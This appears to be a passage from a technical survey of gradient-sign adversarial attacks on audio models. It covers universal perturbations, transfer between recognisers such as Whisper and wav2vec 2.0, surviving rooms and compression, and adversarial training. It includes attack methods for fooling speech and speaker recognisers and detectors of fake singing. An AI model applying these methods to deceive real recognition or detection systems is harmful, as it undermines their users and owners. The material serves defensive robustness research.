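| FGSM | 0.2 | 77.2% | 62.3% |
| Iterative | 0.2 | 92.3% | 0.8% |

The defence seems to stop the iterative attack almost completely when the attack uses approximate gradients, but does nothing at these budgets when the attack uses exact gradients. One likely reason is that the spectrogram discards phase. Raising an input sample doesn't raise the same sample of the generated waveform, so a gradient that assumes it does will often have the wrong sign.

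Two results in the approximate column suggest that something is wrong with the attack. First, FGSM does more damage than the iterative attack at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The gap is 10 to 15 points across a whole test set, which suggests that the steps are following a useless direction rather than failing for an ordinary reason such as oscillation. FGSM probably does better only because it adds more noise. Second, accuracy is 92.3% at ε = 0.2, a budget large enough to erase nearly all of the speech.

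Adding steps doesn't help when the direction is wrong. Joshi and colleagues also ran 100 iterations with approximate gradients at ε = 0.01, and accuracy stayed at 99.4%. The attack would appear to have converged if tested by doubling the number of steps.

DefenseGAN, another defence in the same study, searches for the most similar spectrogram that a generator network can produce. The researchers could attack it only with approximate gradients, but accuracy still fell to 2.8% at ε = 0.01, which proves that harmful perturbations exist. High accuracy would have been much weaker evidence that the defence works, since the approximation could have made the attack fail.

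Random noise makes the result harder to interpret even when every part of the model has an exact gradient. When Joshi and colleagues added strong random noise to the recording before the vocoder, accuracy under the iterative attack with exact gradients was 86.7% at ε = 0.01, versus 0.8% without it. Some of this improvement may be real, because the noise can mask a small perturbation, but the noise also makes the signs of each gradient less reliable. It would help separate the two effects to average the gradient over more draws of the noise and check whether accuracy falls.

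## Do the perturbations carry over to other recordings, other models and real rooms?

I-FGSM computes a perturbation for one recording and one model, and it assumes that the model receives exactly the samples the attack produced. An attacker can fairly easily compute a single perturbation that works on most recordings. Perturbations transfer much less reliably to other models, and finely tuned ones usually fail when played through a loudspeaker in a room, unless the attacker has planned for this.

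### One perturbation for many recordings

A universal perturbation v is a single signal that the attacker can add to any recording without computing new gradients. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, used iterative sign steps to find one for DeepSpeech. They looked for a v that met two conditions:

‖v‖∞ < ε, and CER(C(x), C(x + v)) > 0.5 for most recordings x.

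C(x) is the model's transcript of x. The character error rate compares two of the model's own transcripts, so the model's mistakes on clean speech don't count as successes. A few misspellings are not enough to reach the threshold of 0.5.

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and works through 5,000 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings. It skips any clip whose transcript v already ruins. For each of the others, it looks for a small addition r by minimising

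J(r) = c · ‖r‖₂² − L_CTC(f(xᵢ + v + r), C(xᵢ)).

The first term keeps r quiet, and the second raises the CTC loss on the clean transcript. The search uses the sign step

rₙ₊₁ = Clip{rₙ − α · sign(∇J(rₙ))},

with α = 5 on the 16-bit integer scale and c = 0.5. Clip keeps v + r within ε. When the clip's CER passes 0.5, the algorithm adds r to v and moves on. A change that ruins one transcript can repair another, so the algorithm goes through the clips repeatedly until v succeeds on a chosen share of separate validation clips.

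Without the penalty on r, the inner search would be I-FGSM starting from v. With c = 0.5, the penalty's gradient at each sample equals r. If the code measures r in 16-bit quantization steps, a sample that has just moved by 5 has a penalty gradient of 5, and the next sign step returns it to zero unless the CTC gradient is larger. The search would then barely get beyond one step per clip. Since the attack works, either single steps add up well over thousands of clips or the code scales the penalty differently.

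The perturbation is 150,000 samples long, about 9.4 seconds. The researchers trimmed it to fit shorter recordings and left the end of longer ones unchanged. The table shows how often it succeeded on DeepSpeech and on a WaveNet-based recogniser that was not used to compute it.

| ε | DeepSpeech, training clips | DeepSpeech, unseen clips | Mean CER, unseen clips | WaveNet, unseen clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
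| 100 | 57.5% | 56.1% | 0.64 | – |
| 150 | 72.8% | 72.5% | 0.82 | 27.0% |
| 200 | 83.3% | 80.5% | 0.95 | 31.2% |
| 300 | 89.5% | 89.1% | 1.11 | 42.1% |
| 400 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 1.07 | 63.3% |

The perturbation works almost as well on unseen clips as on the training clips, so it exploits something general about the model. Uniform random noise with the same max norm succeeded much less often. The paper's text gives a success rate of 65% at ε = 100, but its table gives 56%. The text also reports 80.47% at ε = 200 after training on only 1,000 clips, the same figure the table gives for the main experiment. Either the other 4,000 clips did not improve the success rate or one of the figures is in the wrong place.

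Neekhara and colleagues describe the perturbation at ε = 300 as 32 dB quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. They compared peak levels, as Carlini and Wagner did. For speech with an RMS level of 0.05, the lowest possible SNR at this ε is about 15 dB, so listeners would probably hear a hiss.

Universal perturbations can also be targeted when the model gives one label per clip. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) reports an average success rate of 83.8% at ε = 0.01 (range 53% to 95%) and 99.95% at ε = 0.05.

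Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, put a short universal segment of noise before the speech to make Whisper end its transcript immediately. A 0.64-second segment with ε = 0.005 emptied the transcript of every test recording on the tiny English model and 98% on the small one. Random segments never emptied a transcript, even at ε = 1. Halving ε reduced the rates to 74% and 9%. A 0.4-second segment at ε = 0.005 still emptied 80% and 95% of the transcripts, but inserting a segment of this length half a second into the recording emptied only 0.5% and 8%.

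Wong and Shen used AdamW, a variant of Adam, so these are not I-FGSM results. Most of the results come from a single run, so differences of a few points are unreliable. The attack only has to change one early decision, much like the attack on Whisper's language detection described earlier.

### Transfer between speech recognisers

In the table above, raising ε from 300 to 400 didn't improve the success rate on DeepSpeech but increased it by 21 points on WaveNet. Some of that increase may come from the perturbation simply being louder. Neekhara and colleagues compared their perturbation with random noise only on DeepSpeech, so it is unclear how many of WaveNet's transcripts random noise would have ruined.

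A perturbation that works on many recordings may not work on other models. When Wong and Shen tested each segment on the other size of Whisper, at ε = 0.005, no transcript came out empty and the word error rate hardly changed.

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared seven recognisers on LibriSpeech. Two use CTC, one with an encoder built from LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) and the other with a transformer encoder. Two more have the same encoders plus a decoder that writes one token at a time. The other three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, which first learns from unlabelled speech and then learns to transcribe from labelled recordings.

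Olivier and Raj attacked each model directly with 100 steps of PGD, under an L2 limit and under a max-norm limit. Models with decoders had lower error rates under attack than encoder-only models, and transformers resisted better than LSTMs. The ranking was almost the same for both norms, except that the transformer with CTC did relatively better under the max norm.

A targeted attack with Adam reversed part of this ranking. It made every transformer and wav2vec model output the chosen sentence on all recordings, but succeeded on only 66% of them for the LSTM with a decoder. Olivier and Raj suggest that the decoder models' extra depth may obscure the gradient, in which case these models are less robust than the PGD results suggest.

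They then tested perturbations from one model on another. The next table gives results for L2 perturbations, not sign-gradient steps, at an SNR of 25 dB.

| Computed on | Tested on | What the models share | Clean WER | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, CTC | LSTM, decoder | encoder | 5.0% | 121% |
| Transformer, CTC | LSTM, decoder | training data | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| LSTM, CTC | Transformer, decoder | training data | 4.1% | 34.3% |
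| wav2vec base, 960 hours | wav2vec base, 100 hours | pretrained weights | 6.3% | 80.0% |
| wav2vec base, 100 hours | wav2vec base, 960 hours | pretrained weights | 3.5% | 84.4% |
| wav2vec base, 960 hours | wav2vec large | pretraining method | 2.9% | 45.9% |
| wav2vec large | wav2vec base, 960 hours | pretraining method | 3.5% | 37.5% |

A max-norm experiment gave a similar pattern. Olivier and Raj used the wav2vec base model, not yet trained to transcribe, and perturbed recordings to change its internal features as much as possible. At 20 dB, this raised the WER to 82% and 96% on the two recognisers built from that model. The WER was 10% on the large wav2vec model and between 8% and 23% on the four other recognisers.

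Olivier and Raj conclude that self-supervised pretraining, the stage that uses unlabelled speech, makes perturbations transferable. Their best evidence is a targeted attack computed on the large wav2vec model. When they tested it on the base model, the output had a WER of 63% against the attacker's target sentence, compared with at least 86% for recognisers without this pretraining. The two wav2vec models have different sizes and didn't start from the same weights, so shared weights can't explain the result.

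However, shared weights seem to explain the highest error rates. The perturbation transferred best between the two LSTM recognisers, which have the same encoder and no self-supervised pretraining. Perturbing the base model's features hardly affected the large model, even though both had self-supervised pretraining. Under either explanation, a company that builds a private recogniser from a public pretrained model faces the same practical risk, because attackers can compute perturbations on the public model.

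Targeted attacks transfer worst. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) tested targeted PGD perturbations on copies of a recogniser retrained from different random starting weights. In its easiest test, the target was the model's second most likely transcript, which was almost identical to the original. Only 6.5% of low-distortion perturbations and 40% of high-distortion ones transferred. For the third most likely transcript, the rates were 3% and 31%. The audio-CAPTCHA perturbations described earlier transferred much better to other recognisers, but they were untargeted and clearly audible.

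### Does iteration overfit to the source model?

On images, Kurakin and colleagues found that single-step perturbations transferred better than iterative ones, and they suspected overfitting. *QFA2SR* (2023), a study of speaker recognition, explains this idea by comparing the attack to training. An input updated over many steps may overfit to a fixed model, just as a model may overfit to a fixed dataset. If so, transfer should get worse as the number of steps grows.

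Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *AS2T*, tested whether perturbations transfer between models, using 14 speaker-recognition models, ε = 0.002, α = ε/5 and between 2 and 30 steps. Transfer generally improved with more steps, though it stayed flat for some pairs of models. Iterative attacks with few steps transferred worse than FGSM, but with more steps they overtook it on some pairs.

The coverage condition explains the poor start. Two steps of ε/5 can use only 40% of the budget, while FGSM uses all of it, so the few-step attack produces a quieter perturbation.

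FGSM kept its lead on some pairs of models, such as from Xvector-P to HuBERT, and loudness may be the reason there too. Perturbations from 12 of the 13 other models lowered HuBERT's accuracy by between 20 and 35 points, however different those models were. HuBERT may be sensitive to almost any noise at this level, in which case the louder perturbation would lower its accuracy more. Testing random noise of the same size would show whether this is true.

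The choice of models affected transfer more than the attack's settings did. Accuracy fell most, by 58.6 points, when perturbations made on Xvector-C were applied to Xvector-P, which has the same kind of architecture. It fell by 0.7 points from HuBERT to Res34-V, a convolutional model. With a randomly chosen target speaker, even the best pair reached only 17.8%.

Transfer can also work in one direction and not the other. Perturbations computed on SincNet lowered GE2E's accuracy by 36.6 points, but those computed on GE2E lowered SincNet's by only 4.3. Chen and colleagues explain this with the linear approximation. If the second model's gradient is g, a perturbation within ε can raise its loss by at most ε · ‖g‖₁, so a larger gradient allows a larger increase in loss. The actual increase may be far below this limit. Ivector had by far the largest gradient in their study, yet perturbations from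 each of ten of the 13 other models lowered its accuracy by less than five points.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that transfer depends less on how similar two models are than on how robust the perturbation is. In one of its examples, an attack that allowed for random noise during the computation transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to iFlytek, a commercial one. The standard remedies for overfitting also try to make the attack less dependent on any single gradient. Momentum averages over past steps, and on images it more than doubled the transfer of I-FGSM. Input variation, or DI-FGSM, randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient, for example by resizing and padding an image.

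In *Escaping the Linearity Trap*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies on detectors of computer-generated singing. They computed perturbations on stand-in models and tested them on 24 detectors, with ε = 0.01. The table shows how often the attack made a detector accept fake singing it had previously caught. The averages weight each detector equally.

| Attack | Average | Lowest | Highest |
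|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.9% | 10.1% | 74.6% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 46.2% | 12.7% | 80.7% |
| DI-FGSM (input variation) | 73.1% | 43.4% | 93.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 76.3% | 48.6% | 93.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 75.8% | 27.5% | 93.3% |
| MARS, the study's own attack | 89.4% | 54.8% | 98.8% |

MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, did better than PGD on 13 detectors and worse on 11, so the large gain seen on images didn't appear here. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of momentum, because the researchers took the settings for MI-FGSM from earlier audio work and used their own for PGD. Input variation helped much more, as did VMI-FGSM, which steadies each step using the variation in nearby gradients. But Carlini and Wagner's attack did equally well on average without any feature designed for transfer, so the choice of loss and optimiser may matter as much as these remedies. The comparison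 includes no single-step attack, so it can't show whether FGSM would have transferred better than PGD.

In the 2026 study described earlier, Liao, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on Whisper small and tested them on other speech recognisers. Most waveform attacks, including PGD and MI-FGSM, transferred poorly to recognisers based on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, often leaving the WER close to its clean level. Their own attack, which perturbs the internal features of a pretrained speech model and rebuilds the sound with a vocoder, raised the WER to 39.8% on HuBERT, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 53.0% on Whisper large.

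Rebuilding speech with the vocoder but without the attack loss gave a WER of only 6.6% on Whisper small, so the vocoder alone doesn't seem to cause these errors, at least on that model. MARS also works with the features of pretrained speech models, so both 2026 results suggest that a perturbation transfers better when it changes features that many models use than when it changes the waveform along one model's gradient.

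### What a room does to a perturbation

In a room, sound reaches the microphone directly and also by way of reflections from walls and furniture, which arrive later and weaker. This is reverberation. The room impulse response r describes it as a list of delays and strengths, and the recorded signal is the convolution

y[t] = r[0]·x[t] + r[1]·x[t − 1] + r[2]·x[t − 2] + …

Convolution is linear, so the room changes the speech and the perturbation separately: r ∗ (x + δ) = r ∗ x + r ∗ δ. A good recogniser can still transcribe the reverberant speech r ∗ x, but r ∗ δ is no longer the perturbation the attack computed.

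Suppose a perturbation moves every sample by ε with an irregular sign, and a simplified room adds three reflections, far fewer than a real one, with strengths of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. When all three have the opposite sign to the direct sound, the result is ε · (1 − 1.2) = −0.2ε, so the perturbation changes sign. With random signs, this happens to one sample in eight, and many others shrink.

Loudspeakers and microphones distort the signal by amplifying some frequencies and weakening others. Microphones also pick up background noise. The recording may start at a slightly different moment, so the front end cuts it into different frames.

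MP3 compression saves space by storing barely audible sounds, such as quiet perturbations, less accurately. An attack that hides its perturbation by masking may therefore be especially vulnerable to compression.

Finely tuned perturbations have little margin for any of these changes. Attacks such as Carlini and Wagner's look for the smallest perturbation that works, which lies just beyond the point where the model's answer changes. Carlini and Wagner found that slight random noise stopped their minimal examples from working, even when it was too weak to affect the model's transcripts of normal speech. The perturbation had to be about 10 dB louder (three times the amplitude) to survive such noise, and about 15 dB louder (nearly six times the amplitude) to survive MP3 compression.

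I-FGSM keeps raising the loss within its budget after it first fools the model. This should leave more margin, but the experiment with printed photographs showed that its perturbations can be more fragile than those of FGSM.

### Survival after filtering and compression

Liao, Zhang and colleagues took recordings altered by sign-gradient attacks and processed them in three ways before giving them to Whisper small. A low-pass filter removes high frequencies, *WaveGuard* is the mel-spectrogram defence described earlier, and AudioPure cleans the sound with a generative model. The table gives the WER on English audiobooks.

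| Attack | No processing | Low-pass filter | *WaveGuard* | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 6.5% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| MI-FGSM | 77.7% | 39.2% | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 42.0% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Feature-vocoder attack | 75.4% | 68.4% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

Filtering removed most of the damage done by PGD. This fits the earlier observation that sign steps spread a perturbation over many frequencies, including high ones that speech recognition hardly needs. Adding momentum helped the attack survive filtering much better, though this may again be partly because the perturbation was louder. These attacks didn't account for the filter, but an attacker who knew about it could include it in the computation, since a low-pass filter has a simple gradient.

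A universal segment placed before the speech was even more fragile. It raised Whisper small's WER to 99.5%, but the low-pass filter reduced it to 7.5%, almost the same as for clean speech.

*MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) tested single-step FGSM on speech features. Converting the perturbed features back to audio lowered the error rate, and so did compressing that audio to MP3, but neither step brought it down to the level for clean speech.

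*Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019) reports more detailed survival rates, but for L-BFGS, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, none of which uses sign steps. The table shows the results for five classifiers on the attacked clips after each change.

| Change | Still the attacker's label | Correct label again | Another wrong label |
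|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 320 kbit/s | 91.6% | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| MP3 at 128 kbit/s | 83.7% | 15.7% | 0.6% |
| MP3 at 48 kbit/s | 45.0% | 50.2% | 4.8% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 3.4% | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| Reverberation of a large hall | 4.1% | 67.1% | 28.8% |

For an untargeted attacker, any wrong label is a success, so about a third of the attacks still worked in the hall. However, the same reverberation changed the label of 17% of unattacked clips. The perturbations were also extremely quiet, with average SNRs between 50 and 56 dB. White noise at 20 dB is at least 30 times larger in amplitude, so it isn't surprising that it overwhelmed them. I-FGSM at a typical audio budget is much louder and might do better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

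### Attacks that allow for the room

An attacker who doesn't know the room can compute the gradient over many simulated ones. At each step, the attack passes the current recording through K randomly chosen transformations T₁ to T_K, such as different rooms and levels of noise, and averages the gradients. For I-FGSM the update would be

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign((∇ₓJ(θ, T₁(xₙ), y) + … + ∇ₓJ(θ, T_K(xₙ), y)) / K)}.

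Changes that help in only one room tend to cancel out, while those that help in most rooms remain.

Chen and colleagues used this kind of averaging against speaker identification, with K = 10 and 400 steps, or 4,000 gradients per recording. They replaced sign steps with Adam because it was more efficient. At ε = 0.008, the ordinary attack succeeded on 80.0% of recordings after the researchers applied impulse responses measured in real rooms, and on 7.5% in white noise at 10 dB. Averaging over simulated rooms and noise raised these rates to 100% and 99.8%.

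The ordinary attack's high survival rate shows that reverberation doesn't always undo a perturbation, particularly when the perturbation budget is large and any wrong speaker counts as a success. Targeted attacks on transcripts fail more easily. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Carlini and Wagner's examples never succeeded in simulated rooms, while examples designed for unknown rooms succeeded more than 60% of the time.

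Other researchers have played attacks through loudspeakers. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reports that targeted examples worked on DeepSpeech in all ten attempts, both through a loudspeaker and over FM radio. *Imperio* (2019) tested attacks in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, and found that attacks designed for many different rooms worked better than attacks tailored to the actual room. Liao, Zhang and colleagues played 100 utterances through a loudspeaker and recorded them on smartphones. The WER was 7.5% for clean speech and 78.2% for speech under their feature-vocoder attack. They didn't report the same test for PGD or MI-FGSM, so it is unclear whether the difference that filtering revealed between these attacks holds in a room.

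## What happens when models are trained on these perturbations?

In adversarial training, an attack perturbs batches of training examples, and the model learns to give the right answers for the perturbed versions. The attack can be either FGSM or I-FGSM. FGSM takes much less compute, but models trained with it often resist only single-step attacks.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as one optimisation problem inside another:

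min over θ of the average, over all examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which FGSM attempts in one step and I-FGSM in several. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. It holds δ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss at x + δ. Old perturbations may not work after the weights change, so the program computes new ones for every batch.

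A linear model illustrates how adversarial training affects the weights. Suppose the model is right whenever its score, the weighted sum of its inputs, is above zero. The worst perturbation lowers the score by ε·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes. Model A puts a weight of 1 on a single input with value 1, for a score of 1. Model B puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 inputs with value 0.2, for a score of 2. With ε = 0.15, A's score can fall to 0.85 and B's to 0.5. Adversarial training therefore favours A, although ordinary training favours B for its higher clean score. The weak inputs that A ignores may still help on clean data, which is one reason adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy.

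The compute needed for training on I-FGSM examples grows with the number of attack steps. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. FGSM training computes two, because the attack also needs a gradient for the input. Training with N steps of I-FGSM computes N + 1, so ten-step training needs 11 gradients per batch, 5.5 times as many as FGSM training. Including clean examples can add to this.

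### Label leaking

A model trained with FGSM can learn to recognise the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues found this when they trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with FGSM. The model correctly classified 87.0% of FGSM images at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of clean images.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern of signs depends on that label. If images of dogs tend to receive similar patterns, the model can learn to associate those patterns with the label "dog" and rely less on the picture. A high score under FGSM is then weak evidence of robustness.

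The effect disappeared when the model was trained and tested with a single-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't use the correct label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on perturbed ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

Another remedy replaces the correct label with the model's own prediction. Kurakin and colleagues recommended this for testing, but it worked poorly in training. The resulting model scored 40% to 43% under ordinary FGSM, compared with 37% to 41% for a model without adversarial training.

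Preventing label leaking didn't make the model robust to iterative attacks. Training on examples made with a single step towards the least likely class raised accuracy under that same attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at ε = 16. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and under the basic iterative method it fell from 25.9% to 23.2%. The researchers tried training on iterative examples without benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later succeeded in training on iterative examples for the much simpler task of recognising digits.

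### Catastrophic overfitting

Models trained on FGSM perturbations sometimes become robust to iterative attacks, then suddenly lose that robustness, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reproduced it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data. The model still resisted FGSM, so the collapse did not show in the training loss.

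Saving the weights more often showed that the collapse took only about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM no longer pointed in a harmful direction.

In the earlier two-variable example, FGSM also lowered the loss, although much higher values lay within the budget. A model with such a loss surface would look perfectly robust to FGSM. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks (*SORA*, 2026). After training with ε = 8/255, a collapsed model resisted FGSM at some budgets but failed at others, including smaller ones. It had learned to lower the loss at the distance where the training attack always landed. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a milder version, in which networks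 trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that ε. They avoided it by drawing ε at random for each image.

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a model learns to react to instead of the real content. This resembles label leaking. Pan instead points to the weights. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Reversing the collapse would therefore have made almost no difference to the training loss. The explanations are compatible, since a model that reacts to a trigger could also have a low training loss.

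A short iterative attack can also miss the collapse. When Pan tested the model with three steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86%. Three steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its clean value, so the attack could not use the full budget of 8/255.

Several fixes now make single-step training competitive on standard image datasets. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than 20 methods. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, a group of strong attacks that includes Auto-PGD.

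| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| NuAT, a single-step method with an added penalty | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The FGSM row looks better than the account above would suggest because Pan and Yao kept the version of each model that did best under PGD during training, which avoids the collapsed versions. They conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but whether these methods surpass it depends on the comparison. Pan and Yao used weight averaging for the single-step methods, so the last row is the fairer reference. The best single-step method in the table is 0.4 points behind that row but takes less than half the time.

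Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on a set of validation images. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset but none did with it, and accuracy under AutoAttack reached 50.45%. The method needs a ten-step attack after every epoch to detect the problem, and it failed with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

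These fixes may not carry over to other datasets. N-FGSM, which adds extra noise before the gradient step, scored about 48% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in Pan and Yao's comparison. Teymourian and colleagues found that it scored only 1.9% on PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images. Their method, SORA, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss and scored 35.5%. Both studies used images, so a developer who trains an audio model on single-step attacks would have to check for collapse separately.

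Teymourian and colleagues also found that a drop in similarity between the input gradient the attack uses and the input gradient at the perturbed example can be a warning sign. Training can produce the second gradient with almost no extra work. In one run, the similarity began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

### Speaker recognition

The best audio evidence on adversarial training comes from two studies of speaker identification. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network to distinguish 251 LibriSpeech speakers, using 90% of each speaker's recordings for training and the rest for testing. The attacks perturbed the waveform, with gradients passing through a log-mel front end. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.002, which gave an SNR of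 about 30 dB, and the step size was ε/5.

The first study trained its models on equal numbers of clean and perturbed recordings, using either FGSM or ten steps of PGD to make the perturbations. *Adversarial Defense for Deep Speaker Recognition Using Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Pal, Jati and colleagues, 2020) used the same speakers, type of network, perturbation budget and step size, but trained for longer. The last column of the table uses 100 attack steps for the first study and 40 for the second.

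| Study | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 or 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jati and colleagues | Ordinary | 94% | 25% | – | 0% |
| Jati and colleagues | FGSM | 82% | 20% | – | 0% |
| Jati and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 92% | 73% | 48% | 43% |
| Pal and colleagues | Ordinary | 99.6% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pal and colleagues | FGSM | 97.6% | 57.0% | 14.9% | 9.6% |
| Pal and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 97.3% | 88.8% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
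| Pal and colleagues | Hybrid, 10 steps | 97.7% | 90.1% | 81.1% | 78.8% |

In both studies, ten-step training gave far more protection than FGSM training. In the second study, the FGSM-trained model seems fairly robust when tested against FGSM, with 57.0% accuracy. Under PGD, its accuracy falls to 14.9% with ten steps, 11.1% with 20 and 9.6% with 40.

In the first study, FGSM training failed in a different way. The FGSM-trained model scored lower under FGSM than the ordinarily trained one, whereas label leaking and catastrophic overfitting would both produce a high score. The FGSM-trained model's clean accuracy also fell by 12 points, so it may simply have trained badly.

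Training with ten steps also protected against longer attacks. In the first study, accuracy was about 48% after ten attack steps, 45% after 20 and 43% after 100. Jati and colleagues suggest that 20 to 30 steps are enough to take the samples to the edge of the budget. The coverage condition supports this. With α = ε/5, a sample can still reach the edge after up to two early steps in the wrong direction in a ten-step attack, and after up to ten in a 20-step attack. Pal and colleagues found that accuracy stayed fairly stable between 10 and 100 attack steps for their PGD-trained and hybrid models.

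The hybrid method adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss that the attack increases during training. One measures how far the network's outputs for a batch of perturbed recordings are from its outputs for the clean ones, and the other compares the correct speaker's score with that of the highest-scoring wrong speaker. This improved accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack by 3.3 points.

The training schedule may matter much more than the choice of loss. Against ten-step PGD, the PGD-trained network from Pal and colleagues scored 30 points higher than the one from Jati and colleagues. Pal's group trained for 200 epochs using gradient descent with momentum, lowering the learning rate twice, while Jati's group trained for 30 epochs with Adam. Neither study isolates the effect of the schedule, but someone comparing defences could easily mistake longer training for a better method.

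Two further tests show the limits of this protection. Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained model scored only 9% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, probably because training had used only max-norm perturbations. Pal and colleagues also trained a model using only the term that measures how far the network's output moves. It scored over 96% when the test attack raised that same term but 53.2% under 40 steps of PGD, so even an iterative attack can be an unreliable test if it raises the wrong loss.

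Training on random noise instead of adversarial examples did not protect the model against attacks. When Jati and colleagues trained on speech with added white noise scaled to ε, clean accuracy rose to 95%, but accuracy fell from 25% to 17% under FGSM and stayed at zero under PGD.

### Speech recognition

Researchers have used FGSM training partly to improve speech recognition in ordinary noise. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, trained a network that assigns a speech-sound label to each frame. An earlier recogniser supplied the labels by aligning the transcripts with the audio, so the loss was the average cross-entropy over frames. After each batch, they trained the network again on a copy of the batch with FGSM-perturbed features.

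On Aurora-4, a test with several kinds of noise and two types of microphone, average WER fell from 11.05% to 9.49%. It fell most on noisy speech from the second microphone, from 18.11% to 14.75%. On clean speech, WER rose slightly, from 3.21% to 3.51%. On real recordings from buses, cafés, streets and pedestrian areas, WER fell from 30.55% to 28.82%.

A control experiment suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters. Sun and colleagues combined their method with a second technique, in which the network also learns from a model trained on clean speech. The second technique alone gave a WER of 9.70%. Adding FGSM perturbations lowered it to 8.50%, but perturbations of the same size with random signs lowered it only to 9.48%.

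Kürzinger and colleagues tested their trained recognisers on adversarial audio. They trained for five epochs on normal speech and five more with perturbed copies occasionally mixed in, using the moving-window loss either alone or combined with CTC. They drew ε at random between 0 and 0.3. The table gives the WER on TEDlium v2 for the version that used the combined loss.

| Test audio and decoding | Baseline | Adversarial training |
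|---|---|---|
| Clean, without a language model | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| Clean, with a language model | 18.3% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, without a language model | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Adversarial, with a language model | 92.2% | 59.9% |

Kürzinger and colleagues report an improvement on clean speech from 18.3% to 16.5%, but this compares the baseline with a language model to the new recogniser without one. Using the same decoding for both gives nearly the same improvement. A larger problem is that the baseline is a different network, with 50 million parameters compared with 14 million in the adversarially trained one. Without results for the smaller network trained only on clean speech, the effect of adversarial training remains uncertain. They also don't say whether they recomputed the perturbations for each recogniser. If they didn't, some of the improvement on adversarial audio may only reflect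 perturbations transferring poorly from one network to the other.

Neither study shows robustness to I-FGSM, because Sun and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks and Kürzinger and colleagues ran only single-step ones. Single-step attacks can overstate robustness. In the speaker-identification results, a model that scored 57% under a one-step attack scored below 10% under a 40-step attack.

### Randomised smoothing

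Strong attacks take a long time to compute on speech recognisers, so iterative adversarial training is slow. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) avoided this by adding random noise instead. Their defence makes 16 copies of each recording, adds different Gaussian noise to each, transcribes them all and combines the transcripts by a vote on each word. Voting on whole sentences doesn't work, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts.

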